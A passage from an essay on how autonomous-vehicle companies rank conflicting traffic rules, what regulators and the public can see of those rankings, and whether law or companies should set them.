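Companies have disclosed parts of their orders of priority, often after something went wrong. Examples are Tesla's recall report on rolling stops and Waymo's on school buses. Waymo has told reporters that its cars may exceed the speed limit in "extraordinary circumstances", which could cover many situations. But its published account doesn't list which traffic laws its cars treat as hard constraints.

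These fragments are far from a complete order. A complete order would cover every pair of rules that can conflict, along with the thresholds and exceptions. Mobileye's published safety model is more detailed, but it doesn't set the braking values.

Regulators will see more than the public. Under the UN rules, officials or assessors review the manufacturer's safety case, and the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report safety problems. The draft technical regulation also requires cars to store safety data in a standard format. The British government must publish an annual report on how AVs perform, but its draft principles leave out explainability, which it thinks other parts of the framework should handle.

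In Germany, an injured person can demand the stored data needed for a legal claim, and the Bundestag committee allowed the authorities to share non-personal data with universities. These data help people reconstruct what a car did, but they are less useful to a cyclist who wants to know beforehand whether the car behind will cross the line or squeeze past.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. Someone who knows exactly how close they can stand before a car stops could trap its passengers. But a company could publish that its cars cross a solid line only when they are behind a stationary vehicle and have a clear view, without helping anyone block the cars. If its planner is trained end to end and has no written order of rules, the company could instead publish test results, such as how narrow a gap has to be before the car crosses the line.

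### Who should decide?

Strict compliance has a democratic advantage. If AVs wait wherever the law gives them no exception, lawmakers can see from the resulting queues which rules need changing. Companies that quietly program their own exceptions remove the queues, and with them the pressure to debate the rule. Strict compliance also stops a company from deciding how much risk other people should accept to save its passengers time.

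A car cannot strictly obey two traffic rules that conflict, and traffic codes resolve only some of those conflicts. Human drivers also rely on police officers to overlook harmless violations, such as illegally crossing a lane line to get around a broken-down lorry. A car that never crosses the line in that situation may block an ambulance, and the problem would remain until parliament amended the law.

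Companies can act much faster than regulators. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks after the school-bus incidents, while the draft UN technical regulation took about ten years. Companies also see near misses that never reach a court or a regulator. If they must wait for official approval before every change, cars may keep a dangerous ranking for longer.

That is a good argument for letting companies make their cars more cautious without delay, but a weaker one for letting them relax a traffic rule, because they profit from shorter journeys while other people bear much of the risk. A company also chose the school-bus ranking, and the public learned about it only after cars had driven past children.

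If all autonomous cars followed the same public order of priorities, other road users could learn one set of expectations, and companies couldn't compete by building cars that drive more aggressively. But a mistake in that order would affect every fleet at once. Traffic laws also differ between places, so the same order could lead a car to make a pass that is legal in Britain but illegal in California.

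The case for publishing each car's priorities, though, is stronger than the case for giving every car the same ones. The law could fix the few priorities that protect people outside the car and specify who may authorise a breach of traffic law. Companies could rank the remaining rules and publish their rankings. Censi and colleagues designed rulebooks for this kind of division between law and company.

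If two companies rank a pair of rules differently, a regulator could compare the injuries and complaints that follow and, if one ranking proves worse, require the other.
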